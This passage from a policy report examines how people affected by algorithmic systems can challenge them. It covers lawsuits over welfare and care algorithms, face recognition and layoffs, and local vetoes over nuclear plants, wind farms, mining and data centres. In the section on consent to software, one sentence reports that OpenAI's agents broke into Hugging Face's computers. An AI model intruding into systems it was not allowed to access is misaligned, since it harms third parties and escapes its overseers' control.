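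In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of 8,185 people (23 percent) had standing to seek damages on the main claim, that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate. TransUnion had sent those 1,853 people's credit reports to businesses during the seven months covered by the case. The other 6,332 also had misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion hadn't sent those files to any business in that period. The Court compared their position to that of someone defamed in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

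The Court added that people who are only at risk may be able to seek an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial enough. The standing rules can therefore limit a past victim to damages and someone at risk to an injunction. In the invented city, an honest claimant who scored 68 would have received her money on time, so she couldn't sue for a delay. But if her score was rising with each change of address, she might be able to show that a flag was imminent.

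### Stopping a system before the trial

Filing a lawsuit doesn't normally have suspensive effect. The system keeps running unless the claimant obtains a *preliminary injunction*, which can last until the judge decides the case, or a temporary restraining order for a shorter emergency. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), a claimant who wants a preliminary injunction must show that:

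1. she is likely to win the case;
2. she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardship favours her;
4. the order is in the public interest.

The environmental groups in *Winter* wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, arguing that the sonar injured whales and other marine mammals. Lower courts had imposed restrictions because irreparable harm was possible, but the Supreme Court held that such harm had to be likely. It lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged, finding that the need for realistic training outweighed the groups' interests even if the harm was likely. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

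The groups mainly complained that the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. The Court held that even if they won, a judge could order the Navy to prepare one without stopping the sonar. A claimant who proves that an agency skipped an AI impact assessment might likewise get an order for an assessment while the system keeps running. But the national security argument in *Winter* was unusually strong, and a city could not make a similar argument for its welfare software.

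Irreparable harm was also the main obstacle for 26 Meta employees in July 2026. Meta had announced in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs. The employees alleged that it had used AI to target people on medical, parental or family leave, as Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*. They claimed that software scored their keystrokes, messages and use of AI tools, and that their scores fell because it kept measuring them while they were away. Meta said that managers, not AI, had made the decisions, using criteria such as job level, past ratings and tenure.

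The employees asked Judge William Orrick to delay their departures while private arbitrators heard their claims. He refused on July 17, five days before the layoffs were due to begin. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that Orrick found "serious questions" about whether Meta had broken the law. But he did not find that the employees were likely to win, because the two sides' accounts conflicted and nobody had yet tested Meta's. He did not consider the loss of pay, health coverage and shares irreparable, because arbitrators could later compensate the employees.

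Four of the employees were in a different position because they held visas that Meta sponsored. They had 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. The judge wrote that these conditions "likely constitute irreparable harm", according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, but he ordered Meta to provide more information. He also left open the possibility of a preliminary injunction, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US Meta employees denied quick relief in AI discrimination case*.

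The employees had asked the judge to preserve their jobs, so even a complete win would not have barred Meta from using the software on others. Wiessner reported for Reuters that the merits were left to private arbitration. That also makes the case less likely to produce a public ruling on whether such scoring is lawful.

### Whom an injunction protects

If the welfare claimant wins, the judge could order the city to stop scoring her but let it keep scoring everyone else. Federal judges used to have more freedom to protect people who were not part of a case. In 2025, several of them barred the government from enforcing President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship against anyone. Later that year, in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, the Supreme Court narrowed those injunctions to what was needed to give "complete relief to each plaintiff with standing to sue".

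Complete relief for one person can still protect others when there is no practical way to exempt that person alone. A face-recognition camera at a station entrance has to scan passengers before it can tell which of them a court has exempted. An injunction protecting one passenger might therefore require the operator to switch the camera off. A city that uses welfare software can exempt one claimant much more easily, by leaving their name off the list it sends to the program.

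A *class action* lets a few people sue for a larger group whose claims have enough in common. The city applies the same scoring policy to all claimants, so one injunction could cover the whole class. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, three people filed a class action in New Hampshire on the day of the *CASA* decision, on behalf of the children affected by the citizenship order. The judge certified a nationwide class less than two weeks later, on July 10, according to a timeline on the website *Trump v CASA*. Stanford Law School's *Trump v. CASA and the Future of the Universal Injunction* notes that judges can also issue preliminary orders protecting a class before they certify it. Courts can still set aside a federal agency's unlawful rule for everyone, but that power does not extend to a city's software.

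Lawyers disagree about how much *CASA* will change. *CASA, Inc. and the Future of Nationwide Injunctions* (Bernabe, 2026) argues that the decision's lasting influence is in doubt because claimants may still get nationwide orders through class actions or broad readings of complete relief. In her dissent, quoted by the immigration lawyers' association AILA, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that people would have to rely on "cumbersome class-action litigation". The New Hampshire case was quick, but it concerned a single written order. Lawyers challenging an algorithm may first have to find out whom it scored and whether it treated them all the same way.

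### Citizen suits

American environmental laws let private people enforce rules that the government has neglected to enforce. Under the Clean Water Act, a resident who believes that a factory is breaching its pollution permit can give 60 days' notice and then sue. The notice gives the factory time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. The resident can ask for an injunction and for penalties, which go to the US Treasury. If she wins, the court can order the factory to pay her legal fees.

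A *citizen suit* therefore doesn't depend on the regulator choosing to act, but the person suing still needs standing. The Supreme Court illustrated this limit in *TransUnion* with a hypothetical factory in Maine. A neighbour whose land it pollutes can sue, but someone in Hawaii who is merely angry about the violation can't, even if Congress has passed a law allowing the suit. The Court reasoned that enforcing the law on behalf of the general public is the president's job.

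The injury needed for standing can be fairly modest. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people living near a South Carolina river had stopped swimming and fishing there because a waste plant was discharging mercury. The Court held that they had standing, even though the trial judge had found no proven damage to the environment, because their fears were reasonable and the discharges were happening. The claimants in *Clapper*, by contrast, only suspected the interceptions they complained of.

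A similar clause in an AI law could let a claimant flagged by welfare software sue to enforce a duty to test it, without waiting for a regulator. Legislators have been reluctant to grant that right. Under California's SB 53, for instance, only the attorney general can sue for penalties when an AI company breaks its published safety framework.

State courts can be easier to sue in because the Constitution's limits on standing bind only federal courts. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent, and its highest court has held that they don't have to show any further harm. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union and groups representing people such as survivors of domestic violence sued Clearview AI in an Illinois court. Clearview had built a face-recognition database from billions of online photographs. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to stop offering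 the database to most private businesses nationwide, though police outside Illinois could keep using it.

### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Some affected people have won in court against an algorithm already in use. Idaho's health department used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many of those budgets fell sharply. When the people affected asked why, the department said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in federal court in 2012, arguing that the department had denied these adults due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes away a benefit.

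The court made the department disclose the formula. The state had built it from historical records but had thrown out about two-thirds of them because of errors and missing information. The case took about five years, but early orders restored some budgets, so many people didn't have to wait that long for their care. The case later became a class action for about 4,000 people. In 2016 the judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. Under a settlement the following year, the state agreed to involve the people affected in developing a new method, which took years longer.

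In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for setting hours of home care. The algorithm sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours, and some severely disabled people lost many hours a week. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for several of them in state court in January 2017, arguing that the state had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it.

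The judge quickly barred the department from using the algorithm to cut the claimants' hours, and the state supreme court upheld that order in November. The claimants had described going without food, lying in their own waste and risking falls because nobody was there to help. This harm, unlike the Meta employees' lost pay, could not be repaired later with money.

In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using the algorithm altogether. The department tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked. Lack of public notice was a useful ground because the claimants could prove it without showing that the algorithm was inaccurate. But a ruling on that ground left the state free to adopt another algorithm with proper notice. In 2019 Arkansas introduced a different standardised assessment, and some people again lost care.

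### Face recognition on the São Paulo metro

Brazilian law lets public defenders and associations bring a *public civil action* to protect people's shared interests. In March 2022, public defenders and civil society groups used one to challenge face recognition on São Paulo's metro, which carried millions of passengers a day. They argued that the operator was violating passengers' data protection and other rights by processing their faces without getting their consent or adequately informing them.

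Later that month, a judge ordered the operator to suspend face recognition, but ordinary surveillance cameras could keep running. The groups got the order in a few weeks. They did not have to find a passenger the system had misidentified, which might have taken much longer. The order was provisional, so the judge had not made a final ruling on whether the system was lawful.

### The Dutch SyRI case

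The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It could combine 17 categories of government data, including people's work, housing, education, debts and benefits. A risk model picked out people for investigators to examine. The government used SyRI in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, and did not tell residents whether it had processed their data. It also kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise learn how to avoid detection.

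In 2018 a coalition led by the NJCM, a Dutch association of human rights lawyers, sued the state. The other claimants included privacy groups, an organisation for independent healthcare practitioners, a national council representing benefit recipients, and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. FNV, the country's largest trade union federation, joined later that year. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a submission supporting the claimants.

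The District Court of The Hague heard the claims of the organisations but not those of the two writers, who had not shown a sufficient interest of their own. Dutch law lets a foundation or association sue to protect the interests its statutes commit it to defend, so the organisations did not need to produce a person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. Finding such a person would have been difficult, because the government didn't tell people about SyRI's results. In an American federal court, the same organisations would probably have failed for the same reason as the claimants in *Clapper*.

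On February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation did not strike the fair balance the European Convention on Human Rights requires between fighting fraud and people's right to private life. The court accepted that the state has a duty to fight fraud and may use new technology to do so. But nobody outside government could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, although the government used it in disadvantaged areas where the danger of bias was obvious. Projects could also begin without adequate independent review.

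The court declared the legislation non-binding, which removed the legal basis for SyRI. The government stopped using it and did not appeal. The case had taken just under two years. The ruling did not prevent parliament from passing new legislation, and in 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law on sharing data between public bodies and some private partners, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

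### A declaration against South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, also won in 2020, but the order he received was much weaker. South Wales Police had used live face recognition near him while he was shopping before Christmas in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and immediately deleted those that didn't match. The police may have scanned about half a million faces.

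There was no record that the software had scanned Bridges, because the police would have deleted any such record. But they did not dispute that he had been close enough to the cameras to be scanned, and the case went ahead. The court was much more generous to Bridges than the American court had been to the claimants in *Clapper*. It helped that Bridges knew where and when the police had used the cameras, while the claimants in *Clapper* could only guess whom the government was targeting.

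Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020 on three grounds:

- The police's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- Their data protection impact assessment was inadequate.
- They had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The court rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. It issued a *declaration*, a formal statement that the police had acted unlawfully. It did not issue an injunction against future use, so the police could start again once they fixed the three faults. They wrote new policies, commissioned tests of the software's accuracy, and were using live face recognition again by 2023.

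The SyRI judgment also left room for repair, but the Dutch parliament would have had to pass a better law, whereas South Wales Police needed only new policies and tests. Bridges' victory would have done little for someone opposed to all live face recognition, but it gave someone mainly worried about careless watchlists and untested software much of what they wanted.

### Collective actions in the European Union

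Under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since 2023, EU countries approve organisations to sue on behalf of consumers. These *qualified entities*, most of them consumer associations, can seek an injunction against a business that breaks any EU law on a list attached to the directive. They don't have to name a consumer who has lost money or prove that the business was careless. They can ask for a provisional order in an urgent case, although a country may require them to give the business two weeks to stop first.

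Article 110 of the AI Act adds the act to that list. A consumer association could therefore go to court over, for example, an app that breached the act's ban on harmful manipulation, without first persuading a market surveillance authority to act. But lawmakers postponed most duties for high-risk systems, so an association can't yet use them against a bank's credit-scoring software.

The directive also covers only businesses whose breaches harm consumers. It would not help the claimants in the invented city and would probably not help employees whose managers use AI to rank them. The GDPR may help them more, because it lets people ask a nonprofit to sue on their behalf. It also allows each country to let nonprofits sue without being asked.

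An approved organisation can still lose its case. In May 2025 the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a higher regional court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, which Meta planned to start doing on May 27. Nobody disputed that the association could bring the case, but the court refused the order on May 23 because it was not convinced that Meta was breaking the law. After a brief review, it concluded that Meta probably had a legitimate interest in using the posts and had given users adequate ways to object.

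### Secrecy and scattered harm

Secrecy can prevent a case from starting, as it did in *Clapper*, or make it hard to prove. In 2016 a defendant in Wisconsin objected that a judge had considered his score from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. Its maker would not reveal how the program weighed the factors. The state's highest court still allowed judges to use the scores, with written warnings about their limits.

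But secrecy can also help challengers win, at least against a public body. Idaho could not defend a formula that the people it affected had no way to check, and the Dutch government lost largely because nobody could verify its model. In 2017 a federal judge let teachers in Houston pursue a due process claim over secret performance scores that could cost them their jobs. The school district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. Due process claims generally don't work against private companies, because the constitutional right protects people from the government.

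When many people each suffer a small or uncertain harm, none of them may have enough reason to sue. A typical job applicant with three or four rejections might never suspect that the same program had caused them. Derek Mobley, who did sue, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination, including by age, which Workday denies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 across the country who chose to join. The group could be enormous, but the decision was preliminary and did not restrict the software.

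### Cost, delay and narrow orders

Lawsuits over algorithms often need statisticians as well as lawyers, as the Idaho claimants' bill for experts shows. In the United States, someone who obtains a preliminary injunction may have to put up money in case the injunction turns out to have been a mistake, though judges can set a small amount or none for people who can't afford it. In England the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, which can deter a person with a good but uncertain case. These costs help explain why legal aid lawyers, unions or civil liberties groups were involved in most of the successful cases.

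A defendant can also try to settle with one claimant before a court rules on the system. Madeleine Masterton challenged Australia's robodebt scheme in early 2019. The government then cancelled her debt and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato. The government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful, and the court made its order in November, about five months after she sued. Without a second claimant, the government might have avoided the ruling by cancelling one person's debt. Hundreds of thousands of others had to rely on a later class action to recover money.

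A company may be able to get round even a permanent injunction. In a dispute between Apple and the games company Epic, a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and showed users a discouraging warning. The judge held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld the finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026, as Perez notes, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention what the company did. If the answer is no, the welfare claimant's lawyers will need to word their request carefully, because an order that forbade the city to use "the number of previous addresses" would still let it use the length of her current tenancy.

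## Local and indigenous consent to risky projects

Under a consent rule, a company can't start a project until it persuades the people nearby, or their elected council, to agree. They can refuse without proving that anything would go wrong, whereas someone who asks a court to stop a system has to find a lawyer, show an injury and persuade a judge. This right to refuse is about the strongest power an affected party can have. Some towns hold it over nuclear plants and wind farms, and some Aboriginal landowners in Australia hold it over mineral exploration.

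### Nuclear plants in Finland and Sweden

A Finnish company that wants to build a nuclear plant first needs a *decision-in-principle*, a government finding that the plant is in the overall interest of society. The government can't make that decision unless the host municipality supports the project, according to *Before construction of nuclear facility*, guidance from Finland's nuclear regulator. Parliament can reverse the government's approval, but it can't approve a plant without the municipality's consent. Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law* describes a draft law under which Parliament would receive a report instead of voting.

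In Finland, a municipality has to decide early whether to accept a nuclear waste store. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, where two reactors already operated, voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent store for the country's spent nuclear fuel. The council had no second veto when the company applied to build the store years later. This rule makes investing in a site safer for a company, but it meant the council had to decide before engineers had finished examining the rock.

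In Sweden, too, the government normally needs the municipal council's approval before it can permit a nuclear plant. For a nuclear waste store, however, it can override a council's refusal if the project is extremely important for the country, unless another site would be more suitable or another municipality has a suitable site and would probably accept. The government has not needed this power for the permanent store, because the waste company looked for a willing host. Voters in the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå rejected further studies in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and the company left both. In 2020 the council of Östhammar accepted the store by 38 votes to 7.

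### Swedish wind farms

Swedish municipalities have had a veto over wind farms since 2009, and they now use it against most projects. *Kommunala vetot landbaserad vindkraft* (Westander and Kaufmann, 2026), a study for the wind industry's trade body, counts 157 onshore projects on which municipalities took a position between 2021 and 2025. Municipalities stopped 119 of them, or 76 percent. In 2025 they stopped 43 of 46, and the three they accepted had 13 turbines in total.

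About half of the 119 projects ended before the developer applied for a permit, after local politicians made their opposition clear. Councils refused 58 of the 96 formal applications (60 percent) over the five years, and 18 of 21 in 2025. The broader count may still be too low, because a developer who gives up after a private conversation with local politicians may leave no public record.

Money may explain some of the refusals, because neighbours live with the noise and sight of turbines that supply the whole country. In September 2024 the government decided to pay municipalities the equivalent of the property tax on wind farms. The share of projects that councils approved rose from 29 percent to 50 percent after the decision, though they considered only 27 projects that year. The government paid nothing in 2025, and refusals reached a record. Municipalities and the wind industry later complained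 jointly that the following year's budget left out more than 80 million kronor of expected support, Energymagz reported. Payment might not be enough by itself. *Beyond the backyard* (Haikola, Anshelm and Niskanen, 2024) describes how organised opposition has grown since 2009 and wind power has become a party-political issue.

Developers also dislike that a Swedish council can withdraw its consent until the permit is final, even during an appeal, so a company may spend years on a project and then lose it. A government inquiry proposed in 2021 that councils should decide early and be bound by their answer, much as in Finland. In 2022, parliament rejected a bill based on the proposal. The government can allow a wind farm without the council's approval, but only by taking up the case under a separate part of the environmental code.

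Experience with the veto doesn't seem to turn people against it. Axelsson, Matti and Pakkala (2026) compared national surveys with municipal decisions and found that residents of municipalities that had both accepted and refused wind farms were more opposed to abolishing the veto and more supportive of sharing the revenue with neighbours.

### Mineral exploration on Aboriginal land

Under the *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976*, traditional Aboriginal owners hold about half of Australia's Northern Territory as freehold that nobody can sell. A company needs their consent to look for minerals there. It applies to a *land council*, a public body that represents the owners, and the council consults them before it agrees or refuses.

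The owners could once refuse exploration and, later, mining. The *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment Act (No. 3) 1987* removed the second veto. Companies had understandably complained that they could spend heavily on finding ore and then be unable to mine it. But the owners now have to decide before anyone knows whether there is ore, how big a mine would be or what it would do to their water. If they allow exploration and the company finds ore, they can negotiate the terms of the mine but can't refuse it.

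The 1987 amendment also generally requires a company to wait five years after a refusal before applying again. In the invented city, a similar rule would prevent the software company from reapplying a month later with version 2.2.

The government can override a refusal if the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice, proclaims that the national interest requires the exploration. Parliament also exempted the valuable Ranger uranium deposit from the start.

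Unresolved applications may have held up more exploration than vetoes did. *Exploration and Native Title*, part of a 2003 Australian parliamentary committee report, recorded that owners had vetoed some applications and that more than half of the original applications were still outstanding. The mining industry claimed that no new mine had opened on Aboriginal freehold land since 1976, apart from some later deposits in one region. The land councils replied that several new mines had supplied ore to existing processing plants, which would otherwise have closed. The committee declined to settle the dispute.

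A company can also use delay to its advantage. If the time for negotiating runs out, its application lapses, but the Territory government has routinely let companies reapply. The Central Land Council and Northern Land Council object in their *Joint feedback on the Mineral Development Taskforce* (2023) that this lets companies hold a place on land they aren't seriously negotiating over.

Most Aboriginal groups elsewhere in Australia have no such veto. Under the Native Title Act 1993, they may have a right to negotiate with a mining company, but the government can approve the mine if the talks fail. The Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements* calls these rights "much weaker". People with and without a veto may suffer the same dust and noise, so the right to refuse a mine doesn't depend on how badly it affects them.

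### Consent in international declarations

Indigenous organisations often ask for *free, prior and informed consent*, meaning consent given without pressure, before a project begins and with enough information to judge it. The phrase appears in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The Declaration's article on mines, dams and similar projects requires governments to consult indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent. Many governments conclude that they must try to get consent but may go ahead if they fail, which would leave indigenous peoples without a veto. Indigenous organisations reply that consent means little if a project can go ahead without it.

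The declaration is firmer about forced relocation and storing hazardous materials on indigenous land, neither of which should happen without consent. But it isn't a treaty, so whether anyone can enforce it depends mostly on national law. The Northern Territory's landowners can rely on a domestic statute, but even they have asked that companies supply enough information for an informed decision.

### Research in Cambridge and Kiruna

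Local objections can stop research as well as mines. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments with *recombinant DNA*, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. The mayor and some of Harvard's own biologists feared that a dangerous microbe might escape. That July the city council called for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended, and the city's universities complied.

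The city then appointed a review board, mostly people with no training in the field, who questioned scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council wrote those safeguards into law the next month. The pause had lasted about seven months and ended well for the scientists, who got clear conditions for starting again. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

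A more recent Harvard project, SCoPEx, never resumed. Its researchers wanted to study *solar geoengineering*, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight from high in the atmosphere. They planned a balloon flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test their equipment without releasing any particles. In February, the Saami Council, which represents indigenous Saami organisations in four countries, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology itself was too dangerous to develop. In March, the project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was going to launch the balloon, pulled out. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

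The Saami Council had no formal veto. It succeeded because the researchers depended on a launch company that didn't want the controversy. A company with its own launch site might have ignored the letter. The flight posed almost no danger to Kiruna. The objectors worried mainly about what the research could lead to worldwide, which American research ethics boards are supposed to leave aside.

### Police surveillance technology

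In 2018 Cambridge adopted an ordinance that requires its police to get the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, including software and cameras. More than 20 American cities and counties have similar ordinances, many based on a model that the American Civil Liberties Union began promoting in 2016. Typically, the police publish a report on what the technology does and a policy for using it, and the council votes after hearing public comment. If the council approves, the police report each year on how they used the technology. Most ordinances let the police skip the vote in an emergency.

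This is the closest existing equivalent to the invented city's veto panel, except that elected politicians hold the veto. Refusals appear to be uncommon, though there seems to be no national count. Councils more often approve a technology with conditions. In 2023, San Diego's council approved streetlight cameras and licence-plate readers against the advice of the city's privacy board. As with research ethics boards, a low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because police may drop their least defensible requests before the vote.

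A technology may stay in use even after a council refuses it. Denver's council has to approve large contracts, and in May 2025 it unanimously refused to extend one for licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock. That October the mayor agreed to a free five-month extension, which didn't need the council's approval.

Police have also used technology owned by others. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019 and required approval for other surveillance tools. During the protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020, the police watched crowds through more than 300 cameras belonging to a business association. Activists sued, but a judge ruled for the city in 2022. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked police elsewhere to run face searches for them. In 2025, it reported that police in New Orleans had received live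 face-recognition alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules allowed only limited searches.

San Francisco voters weakened the rule in March 2024 by passing a measure that lets police try a new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval, so a council's veto may be stricter than residents want.

Reviewers can also fail to notice that a system uses AI. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's surveillance ordinance in 2019 and found notable cases where city employees had not recognised that a technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council that doesn't know a camera contains such software may not ask how often the software misidentifies people.

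### Refusals of data centres

Americans have had much more success stopping data centres, the buildings that AI runs in. A large data centre needs land, water and a lot of electricity, and usually a local permit. By August 2026, more than 500 US towns and counties had blocked or restricted data centres, as Stan (2026) reported in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*.

Community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025, according to data from the climate company Relae (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ended four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

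Other trackers give larger figures, partly because they count different things. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of officials, filings and local media. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and the second-quarter figures in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) include projects that opponents only delayed.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
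|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, via Johnson | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

The dollar figures are rough, since Heatmap's total for the same three months is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks its total is probably too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned cost. It also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were canceled. Police surveillance requests seem to fail far less often.

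Residents sometimes vote directly on projects. On November 3, 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They passed five full bans and twelve partial ones, though nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves a continuing veto over any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or takes more than half a million gallons of water daily. Places with an active dispute are the most likely to hold a vote, so these results don't show what Americans in general think.

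Some governments now act before a developer arrives. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes moratoriums that give officials time to write rules on land, water and electricity. According to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), New York's governor in July barred new large data centres across the state for up to a year. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a bill with strict permanent rules was on its way to her desk by early December.

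### Power over the building but not the model

Land-use law lets a council decide what people may build in a place and how much noise, traffic or strain on the water supply the neighbours must accept. It doesn't let the council judge the software a data centre runs. A council that refused a permit because it disliked a company's chatbot would probably lose in court, since the chatbot's answers have nothing to do with the land. In Memphis, residents have challenged permits for the gas turbines that power xAI's data centre, but winning would give them no say over what xAI's chatbot, Grok, tells its users.

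A data centre permit would be a poor tool for controlling AI models. One data centre may serve hundreds of customers, and what they run on it changes constantly. If a town refuses the permit, the company can rent computers in another state, and an AI system may still sort the residents' job applications.

Enough refusals could slow AI development overall by making computing power scarcer, which may be a reason for people who want slower progress to support them. But refusing a data centre can't block only the harmful uses of AI, because the same servers could be used to score people for welfare fraud or to search for new drugs. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the human rights institute IHRB, attributes both the anger over data centres and the unease about advanced models to the same failure to share power. It proposes enforceable agreements between companies and local communities for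 data centres, and international standards and independent audits for advanced models.

### Consent to software without a site

Local consent can work for software when a local body uses it. Unlike a reactor, the invented city's fraud software has no physical site, but a city department runs it, the claimants are listed, and the council could require consent. Police surveillance ordinances already apply this idea. Their main weakness, which consent rules for nuclear plants largely avoid, is that police can borrow a system from someone outside the council's authority.

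Local consent is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Finland and Sweden needed only one willing municipality for their nuclear waste, which worked because the burden would fall mostly on the place that agreed. If one town could consent to a model that people use everywhere, the company would look for the town with the most to gain in taxes and jobs, and that town would be accepting risks on behalf of everyone else. Requiring every town's consent would let any one of them block the model for the whole world.

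Each place could instead decide for its own territory, as Italy did when it restricted ChatGPT. This gives people some control over the systems that local employers, schools and agencies use, but it protects them less well from what others do with a model elsewhere. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers even though Hugging Face was not using the agents, and a town that bans an image generator can't stop someone abroad from making a fake nude of one of its residents.

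Ownership might give some communities a firmer basis for refusing, as it does in the Northern Territory. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has collected hundreds of hours of recordings to build speech software for the Māori language, and it has refused to give them to outside technology companies. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on internet audio, some of it in Māori. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked the Māori people. It could withhold its own recordings, but it had no right to stop OpenAI from using other recordings of the language.

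## Whether affected people should hold a veto

Te Hiku could withhold its recordings because it controlled them, but the welfare department in the invented city already has the claimants' records. The claimants could therefore veto the fraud software only if a law gave them that right. The alternative is to let the department go ahead and pay for the harm it causes.

### Consent or compensation

Suppose everyone agrees that honest claimants have a right to be paid on time. The law can protect that right in several ways. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished three:

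- Under a *property rule*, nobody may take the right without the holder's agreement, at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a *liability rule*, someone may take the right without agreement by paying a price that a court or other public body sets.
- If a right is *inalienable*, the holder may not sell it even willingly.

One house can have all three kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and a court may refuse to recognise a sale the owner made while drunk.

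A veto works like a property rule, because the department would need people's consent before scoring them. Under a liability rule, it could score them without consent but would have to compensate honest claimants for late payments. Suppose the software wrongly delays 240 claims a month by six weeks each, and a court values the delay at $50 a week per claim. The department would owe $72,000 for each month's claims. If the software prevented $100,000 a month in fraud, the department would keep running it.

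That is a reasonable result if $300 makes up for a six-week delay, but it doesn't for a claimant whose landlord has evicted her in the meantime. Calabresi and Melamed describe a similar problem with land. An owner says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, though his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or attached to the place. Officials can't tell, so they pay the market value and some owners get too little.

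Calabresi and Melamed also identified a rule that earlier writers on pollution had missed, under which neighbours may stop a factory from polluting but must compensate it. Under a similar rule, welfare claimants could have the software switched off if they paid the department for its lost savings. Few claimants could afford this, though a public fund might pay for them.

### Reasons to require consent

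The simplest argument for a veto is that people shouldn't be exposed to a risk unless they agree to it. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial, however useful the trial would be to others. But the law can't require consent for every risk. As Calabresi and Melamed point out, drivers would have to negotiate with everyone they might injure before setting out, which is why the law mostly handles accidents through damages. The argument is more convincing when a serious risk falls on a known group who can't avoid it, such as welfare claimants, who can't take their claims to a different department.

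Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make a political version of this argument. They say that an agency using an algorithm to allocate benefits is governing people, so those people should authorise the algorithm through bodies that represent them. They cite *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that New York City had to give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, not afterwards. The case supports protecting people before the harm happens, but it guaranteed only an individual hearing, which gives recipients no power over the method the city uses for everyone.

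A second argument is that affected people notice harms that developers miss. Sahoo and colleagues think affected people know things about how a system is used, and which harms matter most, that advisory consultation can't adequately convey. In the invented city, a claimant who has lived in shelters might see at once why a count of previous addresses is a poor indicator of fraud. This is an excellent reason to consult her, but not yet a reason to give her a veto, because she could pass on the same knowledge as an adviser. A veto adds something when the department hears her warning and has a reason to ignore it.

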